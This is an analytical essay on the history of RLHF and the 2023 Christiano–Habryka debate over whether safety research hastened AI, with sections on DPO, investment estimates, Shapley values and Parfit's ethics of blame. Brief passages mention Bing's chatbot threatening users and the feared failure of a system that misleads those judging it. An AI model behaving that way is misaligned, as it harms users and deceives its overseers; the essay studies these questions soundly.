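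Bing is better evidence about what companies will tolerate. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Microsoft launched it anyway. When the chatbot misbehaved, Microsoft kept it running and for a time limited conversations to five turns. In the 2% example, that limit would cut the share of conversations that go wrong from 26% at 15 turns to about 10%. The limit was a crude substitute for better training and made the product less useful, but it was quick. A company anxious to beat a competitor may launch a chatbot this way rather than wait for RLHF.

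### A thousand good examples

Later research suggested that supervised training could do more with less data than most people had assumed. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which describes the experiment, compares the model to a student who already knows the answer and needs only a few good examples for everything to make sense. If that is right, most of a chatbot's ability comes from its original training, and fine-tuning mainly shows it what kind of answer people want.

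The results were competitive across a wide range of prompts. But *LIMA* reports that the model was "not as robust as product-grade models", because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. LaMDA had shown the same gap between typical and worst answers. The researchers added that writing such examples took a lot of mental effort and would be hard to scale. A company that needed examples for every way users might misbehave would need many more than a thousand.

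LIMA also came after ChatGPT, when everyone could see what a good chatbot answer looked like. Its 1,000 examples show how little data a team needs once it knows what kind of answers it wants. A team in 2021 would also have had to work out what good answers looked like, probably by releasing early versions and watching people use them.

RLHF can also make a model worse when the feedback is poor. *FLASK* (2023) compared Vicuna, an openly available chatbot with 13 billion parameters, with a version given further training with RLHF. The extra training improved logical thinking but made the model worse at every other skill tested. The researchers suspected that the RLHF data was of lower quality than the conversations used for the original fine-tuning. Those were conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared online, so Vicuna had already benefited indirectly from OpenAI's RLHF and is not a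 clean example of a chatbot built without it.

### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

In 2023 researchers found a way to keep RLHF's human comparisons while dropping both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They called it direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best policy under OpenAI's penalty for drifting away from the original model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, that formula also works backwards. Given a policy, it yields the reward for which that policy would be the best possible one:

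r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + C(x)

As before, π and ρ are the trained and original models' probabilities for an answer. C(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log(π/ρ), is each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the original model gives answers A and B a probability of 10% each, and a person prefers A. The policy starts out identical to the original model, so both scores are zero and the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 50%. After some training, the policy gives A 20% and B 5%. If β is 0.5, the scores are about 0.35 and −0.35, and the predicted chance rises to 67%. The training penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.41. This training fits the policy directly to the person's choice, which amounts to supervised learning.

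According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), avoiding a separate reward model is attractive in practice because a reliable one is hard to train and a poor one can badly damage the policy. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), DPO did as well as existing kinds of RLHF or better, including those that used PPO, with almost no tuning. DPO also avoids one weakness of training only on top-rated answers, because every comparison includes a rejected answer for the policy to move away from. But it learns from a fixed set of answers, which doesn't include new mistakes the policy might make as it changes. The 2023 paper leaves open how well DPO handles unfamiliar prompts compared with learning from an explicit reward model.

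DPO's success suggests that much of RLHF's value comes from the comparisons. Panchenko makes a related point in *RLHF without RL*. In the usual method for language models, people's judgements enter only when developers fit the reward model, which is supervised learning, and the reinforcement learning that follows adds no outside information. This is true when developers collect all their comparisons beforehand, but not in the 2017 experiment, where people kept judging new behaviour during training.

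DPO is a substitute for RLHF, but it came out after ChatGPT, and its derivation begins with the objective that RLHF was already using. Without RLHF, researchers might have taken longer to find it. However, Wilson and colleagues had inferred policies from comparisons without a reward model in 2012, so the general idea was already available.

### What human comparisons do now

Developers can now combine RLHF with supervised training. Lambert's July 2026 textbook covers both as parts of one process, which starts with instruction tuning and can include a reward model, reinforcement learning and direct methods such as DPO. It can also include rejection sampling, in which a model writes many answers and developers fine-tune it on the best ones. OpenAI used a similar method instead of RLHF for text-davinci-002, and it is now standard to use the two together.

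Developers also have more alternatives to human comparisons now. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. Lambert expanded his coverage of this approach considerably in 2025. Another language model can also compare answers by following written guidelines, which costs much less than paying people. Lambert is considering a second edition that would present the book as a guide to post-training instead of RLHF.

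People's judgements are still useful where no program can check the answer, as with the two goldfish poems in Lambert's lecture. They can also show whether an AI judge agrees with the people it replaces. But a current chatbot may have learned from demonstrations, human comparisons, AI judgements and automatic checks, so its quality is weak evidence of whether the first popular chatbots needed RLHF.

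## How much sooner did RLHF arrive? The 2023 dispute and its estimates

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, Christiano defended his early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people worried about AI risk thought the work had done more harm than good, because it made language models profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made that case in the comments, where he and Christiano went on to estimate the work's effects in dollars and weeks.

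### Christiano's case that others would have done it

Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team had worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have done the work once it did. In early 2023 he still considered RLHF a minor influence on AI companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important, but that would also give more people a reason to develop it.

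Christiano also argued that because safety researchers are a small part of the AI workforce and aren't trying to speed up progress, their accidental contribution to it should usually be small. This is a sensible starting point, but he accepted that the details of a case could overturn it. RLHF is a likely exception, since safety researchers did much of the early work on applying it to language models.

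Christiano argued that even if RLHF was certain to arrive, working on it early let researchers start sooner on the next problem, judging work too difficult for an unaided person. He said it also steered developers towards a method with a reward they could adjust, and away from improvised fixes. The criticism he found most compelling, which wasn't Habryka's, was that follow-up methods such as debate had mostly failed with models of GPT-3's generation, so safety researchers could have worked on other things while they waited for someone else to build RLHF. Christiano had expected interesting results from Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and later judged that he had underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100.

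### Habryka's case that they hadn't

Habryka replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He denied that this would have happened anyway. He said that in the year and a half between the two releases, no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF pipeline. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his objection. DeepMind had trained a chatbot with RLHF by then, but its team included a former leader of OpenAI's RLHF work, so it wasn't an independent example.

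He also complained that people were inconsistent. For two years he had been telling them that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, they answered that if that were true, commercially minded researchers would already be working on it. Yet they also said the work might well not happen if they didn't do it themselves. He thought Christiano had used the first argument too, but said he might be misremembering.

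The argument Habryka remembered was bad. Commercially minded researchers had mostly ignored RLHF, and within a few years all the leading laboratories were using it. But this doesn't refute what Christiano wrote in 2023, because a method neglected in 2018 can become an obvious thing to try by 2021. In a separate exchange about the same work, he said that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner.

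The long gap after GPT-3 is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had a working RLHF system for summaries in September 2020, only months after it began selling access to GPT-3, but took more than two years to launch ChatGPT, so something besides RLHF must have been missing. Christiano pointed to the improvement in the underlying model from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and the record also suggests that OpenAI was slow to see the appeal of chat.

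### Would a supervised ChatGPT have been as popular?

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to access, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training it only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka identified this as the main point of disagreement. He expected good example conversations to take much more work to produce, and a chatbot trained on them to be harder to control in detail. He especially expected it to be harder to stop the chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that example answers give developers finer control, though the resulting model is worse, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models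 were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

Other readers of the post disagreed along the same lines. One guessed that a chatbot made from imitation and clever prompts would have excited a journalist or investor just as much. Another had tried conversing with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning, and was unimpressed, but admitted that poor prompts might have been to blame. ChatGPT seemed clearly better to this reader on the day it came out. Neither impression separates the effect of RLHF from that of the chat format.

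Schulman's view partly supports both sides. He thought an outsider could have come close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but he told Patel that a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because even excellent answers are hard for a model to imitate exactly. The outsider would have had to correct and retrain the model repeatedly, which he called "non-trivial" and said "looks a bit more like RL". So a supervised ChatGPT was feasible, as Christiano thought, but it would have taken skilled and patient work. A company with a model as strong as GPT-3.5 could probably have done it within a year.

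### Would Schulman have done it anyway?

Christiano gave Schulman as his main example of someone who would have developed RLHF without him. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, according to Christiano, turned to language models because GPT-3 had done so well. Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or "something else equally good".

Schulman's account supports part of this. He told Patel that GPT-2 had not convinced him that language models would change everything, and that he moved his team to work on them only after GPT-3. A reinforcement learning specialist who wants to make a language model useful will soon need a reward, and human judgements are an obvious source.

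Habryka was unconvinced because he thought Schulman was motivated by safety too. He guessed that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. The first claim has some support, since Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The second is hard to reconcile with the practical aims Schulman describes in interviews.

A more serious problem is that Schulman's team got RLHF from colleagues at OpenAI. His example makes it likely that RLHF would have existed, but it is little evidence of when, or of whether a company without such colleagues would have tried it.

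### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano first called this unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by that much, let alone the investment in OpenAI. Habryka answered that he meant the whole industry, including what Google spent internally, and set out his reasoning:

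| Step | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| All investment in AI in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Typical variation between years (50%) | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Half of that variation, due to products | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| $10 billion as a share of the product variation | 20% | 8% |
| $10 billion as a share of all investment | 5% | 2% |

He thought it quite believable that the most successful AI product in years accounted for 8 to 20% of the variation due to products, though every figure was a guess. Another commenter thought the totals were far too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, at $900,000 per employee including equipment, each would need about 55,000 people for AI alone, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. This commenter guessed that the major companies would invest $50 billion in total. A smaller total would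 make it harder to defend $10 billion as a modest share, but if the $10 billion was still right, ChatGPT mattered proportionally more.

Christiano had also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more than 100% of what happened. OpenAI's existence, Google's caution, the invention of the transformer and the release of GPT-3 all affected investment as well, and if each gets billions of dollars, the sum soon exceeds the variation there was to explain. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. When independent causes push investment up or down, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. A hundred causes worth $10 billion each, some raising investment and some lowering it, produce a typical variation of

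√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

Many causes could therefore each have had an effect as large as the one Habryka claimed for ChatGPT. Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he said he would probably accept an increase of 2 to 5%.

They still had to convert money into time. Both wanted to know how much earlier artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Christiano guessed one to two weeks for a general 2 to 5% rise in investment, and less than a week if the rise lasted for only one year. He didn't show a calculation, but a simple one gives similar results. If investment doubles every D weeks, a lasting rise of a fraction x moves the whole curve forward by

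D × log₂(1 + x)

With a doubling every six months, a 2% rise equals about 0.7 weeks of growth and a 5% rise about 1.8 weeks. With a doubling every year, the figures are 1.5 and 3.7 weeks. The formula assumes that progress depends only on money. Christiano listed several things that would change the answer, including how quickly extra spending stops being useful and how much progress depends on skilled people, who take time to hire.

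Taking everything into account, he put the effect of not releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka put it at 8 to 16.

### Where the other weeks come from

Habryka guessed that a dollar attracted by ChatGPT did three to five times as much to bring AGI closer as the average dollar spent on AI. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on AGI research.

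To see what that requires, suppose that half of ChatGPT's money went to AGI research, compared with 5% of AI investment in general, and that everything else counted for a tenth. The multiplier would then be

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 3.8

If only a quarter of ChatGPT's money went to AGI research, the multiplier would fall to about 2.2. Some multiplier is reasonable, because Habryka's total included spending by carmakers and governments that had little to do with AGI. But nobody has traced how companies used the money, so it is unclear whether the multiplier should be two or five.

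Habryka's multiplier gives between 3 and 10 weeks when applied to Christiano's one to two weeks, and less than five weeks when applied to a rise lasting only one year. The rest of his estimate came from expecting the initial investment to lead to more, and from giving some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies. An unlikely effect can raise an average considerably if it is very large, and this is the part of the estimate that evidence constrains least. Days later, UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

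He also worried about competition because he expected regulation to become harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI, and he considered both companies less careful than the existing AGI laboratories. One commenter suggested that large companies might instead welcome rules that they could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not. Christiano did not dispute the general concern, and he thought the number of people entering the field might matter more than the change in dates.

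The remaining disagreement was over replaceability, or how much of ChatGPT's effect would have happened without it. Christiano thought the public would have discovered what language models could do even without ChatGPT, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. ChatGPT can't have sped up GPT-4's training, which had finished in August 2022.

If investors respond to what AI systems can visibly do, GPT-4 would have brought in most of the money a few months later, and ChatGPT's early release made little difference. If the limit is how long companies take to react, hire and build once they notice, ChatGPT moved the whole reaction forward by up to 15 weeks. AGI would not necessarily arrive 15 weeks sooner, because OpenAI and Google were already well funded and working hard before the public noticed. An effect of 16 weeks therefore requires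 either that almost the entire delay carried over to AGI or that the race changed what companies did for years afterwards. An effect closer to Christiano's range seems more likely, although his upper limit of four weeks may be too low.

This comparison assumes that GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement by itself. In October 2023 Christiano told Patel that it might not have, in which case the excitement could have come later, with something like GPT-4.5.

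### Time that gets clawed back

A delay now may also lead to faster progress later. Christiano called this an overhang in his original post. If AI systems are less useful than they could be, people underestimate them and spend less, then spend much more once they realise their mistake. In the October interview, he estimated that slowing AI development by a year would lose half to two-thirds of its value because researchers would later pick up the easy improvements faster. That would leave a real delay of four to six months. If the same rate applied to a release brought forward by 15 weeks, only five to seven and a half weeks of the speed-up would remain.

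He told Patel that the attention ChatGPT received was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than a general acceleration of AI, because it had also led governments to start preparing. He was glad that policy discussions were happening in 2023 rather than a year later, when there would be less time left before AI became dangerous.

His estimate of his own influence was far smaller. In a footnote added to the post much later, he made what he called a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020. A 0.3% speedup over four years is about four days, which matches his estimate that he had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The figure covers his part in early language model training as well as RLHF. He thought the case for harm from safety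 researchers' work rested more on their training of language models than on RLHF.

The estimates concern quite different things:

| What would have been missing | Who made the estimate | How much later AGI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| A 2 to 5% rise in AI investment for one year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| A general 2 to 5% rise in AI investment | Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks |
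| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

None of these is an estimate of how much sooner RLHF arrived. Habryka came closest when he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. That assumes no substitute would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, which Christiano disputed.

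### A world without a safety movement

In 2025 the risk researcher David Manheim imagined a much larger change. In his scenario, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, never talks to Nick Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and hardly anyone takes AGI seriously.

In this world, large language models still appear in 2021, but as a minor service from cloud computing companies, and they are about halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The companies see little reason to pay for expensive human preference data when they can add a list of banned words later. Customers learn to work around the models' faults. By 2026, researchers have found that reinforcement learning from human preferences reduces customer complaints, and vendors sell the result as "variance control". RLHF arrives about four years after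 InstructGPT, because unpredictable software annoys customers.

In Manheim's scenario, the delay to AI in general is temporary. Companies don't train models the size of GPT-4 until 2026, but by then chips have improved so much that training costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. The companies then scale up very quickly, and by 2028 they have mostly caught up with real-world forecasts of fast progress. Almost nobody has prepared for the danger. Christiano expected later progress to recover half to two-thirds of a lost year, whereas the companies in Manheim's scenario recover nearly all the lost time.

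Manheim meant his story as a warning to people who assume AI would have developed slowly and safely if nobody had talked about its risks, and he wrote that it was not evidence. One commenter thought the world of 2025 would have looked much more like the real one than the story suggests, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind. On this view, people already knew the idea of thinking computers from philosophy classes, science fiction and the chess computer Deep Blue, so technically minded people would still have wanted to build better chatbots. Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and investors sped things up slightly, on the same view, and other combinations of people would have done something similar.

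Manheim replied that people too easily treat technology as predetermined. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook, given their incentives, would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. As another example, he said solar power was abandoned for a couple of decades despite being available.

His account of human feedback is believable for the early years, because most researchers before 2017 did think such feedback was too expensive. It is less believable once companies have large chatbots, because a cloud company whose chatbot insulted customers would have had as much reason to pay for human ratings as Google did with LaMDA. The scenario also removes three laboratories along with the safety movement, so most of its delay comes from slower investment in large models and is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

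### What rates of rediscovery can add

Studies of simultaneous discovery provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of ChatGPT. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries look like one person's work only because rivals gave up when they saw the result in print. The telephone is a famous case. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025).

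But as Clancy points out, a list of famous coincidences can't show how often discoveries are duplicated, because nobody has counted the discoveries that only one person made. Systematic studies find far fewer duplicates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, someone else would get there first on about 2.5% of projects. The American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first from 1998 to 2014, while granting millions of patents, which suggests an even lower rate for patents, about 0.02%.

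Part of the difference between science and patents may come from how each gives credit. Michaël Bikard, who searched medical research for pairs of papers reporting the same discovery, explains in INSEAD Knowledge that science lets several teams share credit. Journals sometimes print very similar articles next to each other for this purpose. Technological invention has no equivalent, so duplicate inventions are harder to see. RLHF belongs to both science and technology, since researchers published it and companies turned it into a product.

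War and political division have occasionally separated researchers long enough to test what each side would find alone. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two groups' topics became less similar each year. The Cold War separation lasted longer. Clancy recounts that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. If one community doesn't pursue an idea, another may not either, even if it could.

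This is good evidence against assuming that every useful idea arrives on schedule. It applies only partly to RLHF, because pure mathematics has no customers pressing for a solution. We don't need a base rate to judge whether different groups would find the basic idea behind RLHF, since two groups independently published preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The uncertainty is about when somebody would have funded its use on large language models, and studies of papers and patents rarely measure decisions of that kind.

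The yearly chance of that happening must also have changed. Clancy assumes a constant chance when working out how long a missed discovery would stay missed, but notes that it might rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around it. Suppose the chance that an unconnected group would train a large language model on human comparisons was 3% a year before GPT-3 and 50% a year afterwards. These are invented figures, but they fit the history reasonably well. The probability that someone else would have done it in the three years before GPT-3 is then

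1 − 0.97³ ≈ 9%

Without safety researchers, there is about a 23% chance that nobody would have done RLHF within two years after GPT-3, and about a 6% chance that nobody would have done it within four. On these figures, Habryka was right that the early work was very unlikely to happen without them, and Christiano was right that someone would have done it before long.

The time the work took gives another rough estimate. OpenAI's safety researchers needed about two years, from 2018 to 2020, to get from their first large language project to summaries that people clearly preferred. A product team that started in mid-2020 and worked at the same pace would have reached that point in late 2022, two years after OpenAI did. With stronger models and paying customers, it might have taken half as long. A delay of one to two years for RLHF therefore seems a fair guess, or more if no team had started promptly.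 A popular chatbot would probably have been delayed less, because a company could have launched one with supervised training while still working out how to use human comparisons.

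## How to divide credit and blame when others might have followed

If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year or two, the credit or blame they deserve depends on more than the size of that effect. Other people contributed, and some of them might have developed it on their own a little later. Motives and foresight matter too, since how much damage people do depends on luck as well as on how careful they are.

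### Two ways to divide an effect

The usual method compares the world as it is with the world without one group, and credits the group with the difference. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for an alternative from game theory, named after Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the groups arriving one at a time, and note how much each adds when it arrives. A group's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order:

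φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(groups before i, plus i) − v(groups before i)]

Here n is the number of groups, the sum runs over all n! orders, and v is the value a set of groups would produce without the others.

In a hypothetical case, group A alone would deliver a technique in 2022, and group B alone in 2024. With neither group, it would arrive in 2027. Both exist, so it arrives in 2022, five years sooner than without them.

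If we remove A, the technique arrives in 2024, so the simple difference gives A 24 months. If we remove B, it still arrives in 2022, so B gets nothing. That leaves 36 months that neither group gets credit for, although the world would have lost them if neither had existed. The Shapley value divides up all 60:

| Order of arrival | Months A adds | Months B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 0 |
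| B, then A | 24 | 36 |
| Average | 42 | 18 |

Only A could have supplied the first 24 months, so A gets all of them. Either group could have supplied the other 36, so each gets 18.

The same calculation applies to harm. Suppose each month of earlier arrival brings three units of benefit and two of harm. The simple difference gives A 72 units of benefit and 48 of harm, and the Shapley value gives it 126 and 84. Under either method, A's share of the harm is the same as its share of the benefit.

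### Objections to the simple difference

The simple difference can assign no credit or blame to anyone. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so by this measure neither made a difference. Sempere also imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2 and release it. The first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Again, no one made a difference, because the other nine would have done the damage anyway. Under the Shapley value, each person is responsible for 1 million units.

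The shares of credit or blame that the method assigns can also add up to more than the whole. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, an essay defending the method, gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and both of the judges who voted for her each made the difference. According to the essay, this is no problem, because nothing requires individual contributions to add up to the total. That seems right for finding out what each person's choice changed, but it is awkward for dividing a prize or a bill for damages.

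The method causes a harder problem when people use it to choose what to do. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both have chosen the joint project, each sees that leaving would lose 15 units and gain only 10, so both stay, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. If they used Shapley values, each would get credit for 7.5 units from the joint project or 10 from a separate one, so both would choose separate projects.

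### Objections to the Shapley value

Dividing the total credit among contributors can also lead to bad choices. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can raise the lift and save them all. Five people are available, and one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five stay, each gets a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth stays for the larger share, ten other people die who could have been saved.

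Parfit was attacking a cruder rule that divides the total equally, but the Shapley value also credits each of the five people with 20 lives. Its defenders can reply that if the other four have already decided to help, we should take their help as given and not divide credit for it. That gives the right answer, but it also reduces the Shapley value to the simple difference, because only one person's choice is left to count. To use the method, we therefore have to decide whose choices were still open.

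There is a useful link between the two methods here. Suppose that in the invented example group A doesn't know whether group B exists and thinks the chance is 50%. It expects its work to bring the technique forward by

0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 60 = 42 months

This is A's Shapley value. If A is 90% sure that B exists, the figure falls to 27.6 months. A researcher deciding whether to start a project should use the simple difference, weighted by the chance that others would follow. For two groups, the Shapley value gives the same answer only when that chance is 50%.

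The results also depend on what counts as one group. Suppose A is really two teams, one that knows how to collect human judgements and one that has a large language model, and neither can deliver anything without the other. Their Shapley values are 18 months each. B's rises to 24, more than either team that did the work, because B can deliver alone. Sempere found the same sensitivity in an example about vaccination in India. A charity that sends out reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate agencies.

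B may have done nothing. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but a company that would otherwise have developed RLHF in 2024 might instead have read the published papers and used them. Sempere would still give such stand-ins credit. He writes that if another organisation would have replaced the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes iodised salt, the network should get half the credit for its work. Giving credit this way is odd, and assigning blame this way is much worse, because B would have to answer for 18 months of damage that it only might have done.

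The Shapley value is more convincing when several groups actually did the work. For RLHF, most of the groups that might have followed stopped looking once OpenAI and DeepMind had published. It makes more sense to treat those groups as part of the background and hold the safety researchers responsible for how much sooner the method arrived.

### Two gunmen and one victim

In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This rules out Fred Astaire, for example, even though the man would also have lived if Astaire and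 both gunmen had acted differently.

If both groups in the invented example actually did the work, then under this rule A alone is responsible for the first 24 months, and A and B are together responsible for the other 36. Parfit did not divide joint harm into shares, so he would not have asked whether B's part was 18 months or 12.

Four years later he changed his mind. In the draft paper *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to what people do together. An act can turn out badly without being blameworthy, because blame depends on what the person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had good reason to think his shot would kill, and each deserves blame. If each was certain that the other would shoot, we have to ask why he fired.

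Parfit then contrasted two views of desert. On the first, a murderer deserves more punishment than someone who tried just as hard to kill and missed. On the second, luck makes no difference, and people's desert depends only on what they intended and tried to do. Parfit preferred the second view, although he doubted that anyone deserves anything. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter on acts that make no difference by themselves, also bases wrongness on intentions, contrary to Parfit's 1984 view. It argues that intentions also affect what punishment or compensation a person is liable for.

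"Someone else would have done it" is a good defence only if the person had reason to believe it at the time. Christiano has said that he always expected RLHF to happen sooner or later. If he had good grounds for that in 2018, it counts in his favour, even if others would have taken longer than he thought. Reasons that emerged only after ChatGPT can help to estimate the effect of his work, but they can't excuse his decision to do it.

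### What the safety researchers could foresee

Nobody in the dispute accuses the safety researchers of wanting a commercial race. They intended to reduce risk, so they were not malicious, but they could still have been careless. An example in Parfit's draft shows how to judge such decisions. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, equally likely to be in either, and we can close one of three floodgates. Closing the first saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two would save five on average, so closing the third is right, although it is certain to save one fewer than the best choice would have. We should likewise judge the work on RLHF by the gains and harms the researchers could reasonably expect.

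Christiano expected RLHF to help safety in several ways besides allowing an earlier start on harder problems. He thought few people outside the field would take a speculative flaw in RLHF seriously until someone had built it. A working version would also make it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures he feared most, such as a system that misleads the people judging it. And turning ideas into working systems would give safety researchers practical experience they could use later, even with quite different methods.

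Critics replied that RLHF hides problems by training models to look well behaved. Christiano answered that researchers could still train models without it, and that developers would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. He did accept that if learning from human judgements can't work for much more capable AI, most of the benefits of taking the first step aren't real.

Safety researchers' credit for the gains should be reduced for the same reason as their blame for the harms. If RLHF would have arrived two years later anyway, they can claim credit for about two extra years of work on its failures, not for everything learned from it since. Those years were less useful than Christiano had hoped, because the follow-up methods mostly did not work on the models then available.

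Amodei said in 2017 that safety work might speed up progress a little, so he foresaw the kind of harm critics complain about. Habryka's warnings about selling language models were much stronger, but by his own account they began only around the start of 2021, when Christiano left OpenAI. By then the 2017 experiment, the work on GPT-2 and the summarisation paper were already finished.

Habryka's warnings therefore count more against people who continued working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. By then GPT-3 had paying customers, and the InstructGPT team argued that this kind of training was a good investment. A warning doesn't prove that a researcher should have stopped, since it may be wrong. But anyone who heard one should have had a better answer than the claim that commercial researchers would already be doing the work if it mattered.

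Later decisions also affect how much blame the earlier researchers deserve. OpenAI's managers chose to release ChatGPT, and managers at Google and Microsoft chose to race. Lambert says in his lecture on preferences that RLHF practice has drifted from its original motivation of following human preferences towards making models effective. The people who changed its purpose are responsible for that change, although the original researchers could have expected some of it.

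### Nielsen's argument about the market

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a more general charge against practical alignment work. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he compares it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive messages in 2016, newspapers would still have been giving AI only brief mentions on inside pages.

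*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) develops the argument. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task. Most alignment researchers want to keep such a system under control, but Nielsen thinks the greater danger is the power it would give its users, for example by helping a small group design a lethal virus. Alignment makes AI acceptable to customers and governments, which attracts money and speeds up development. Others can also adapt the same techniques to build less restricted systems.

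He calls alignment "a form of market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for work that improves their products. They have much less reason to pay for laws, institutions and defences against dangerous technology. In a postscript, he uses RLHF as his main example. He writes there that he believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something as bad, more likely, and that he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

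In the discussion of *ASI existential risk*, one reader objected that American and Chinese companies are already racing without restraint, and that alignment research is the only organised effort to make the result good for people. Another thought that better institutions and defences would only delay the danger, whereas a superintelligence that shared human values could provide lasting safety. A third agreed with Nielsen that people can have reason to fear ASI whether or not it escapes control, but said the best response still depends on whether control is possible. If it is, this reader argued, companies and countries should coordinate ASI's development, and if not, they might have to pause it.

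*AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, a LessWrong post, accepts that people who dislike the effects of AI might reasonably oppose research that makes AI more appealing, but says they should mostly focus on blocking harmful uses or AI development itself. Christiano similarly argued that keeping AI unhelpful to slow it down is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

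These replies don't refute Nielsen's claim that alignment work attracts investment, though his evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. Microsoft withdrew Tay, but in 2023 it kept Bing's chatbot running after the chatbot had threatened users, and investment in AI continued. By then ChatGPT had shown what a chatbot could do, so we can't infer from Bing how investors would have reacted if the first popular chatbot had been equally hostile.

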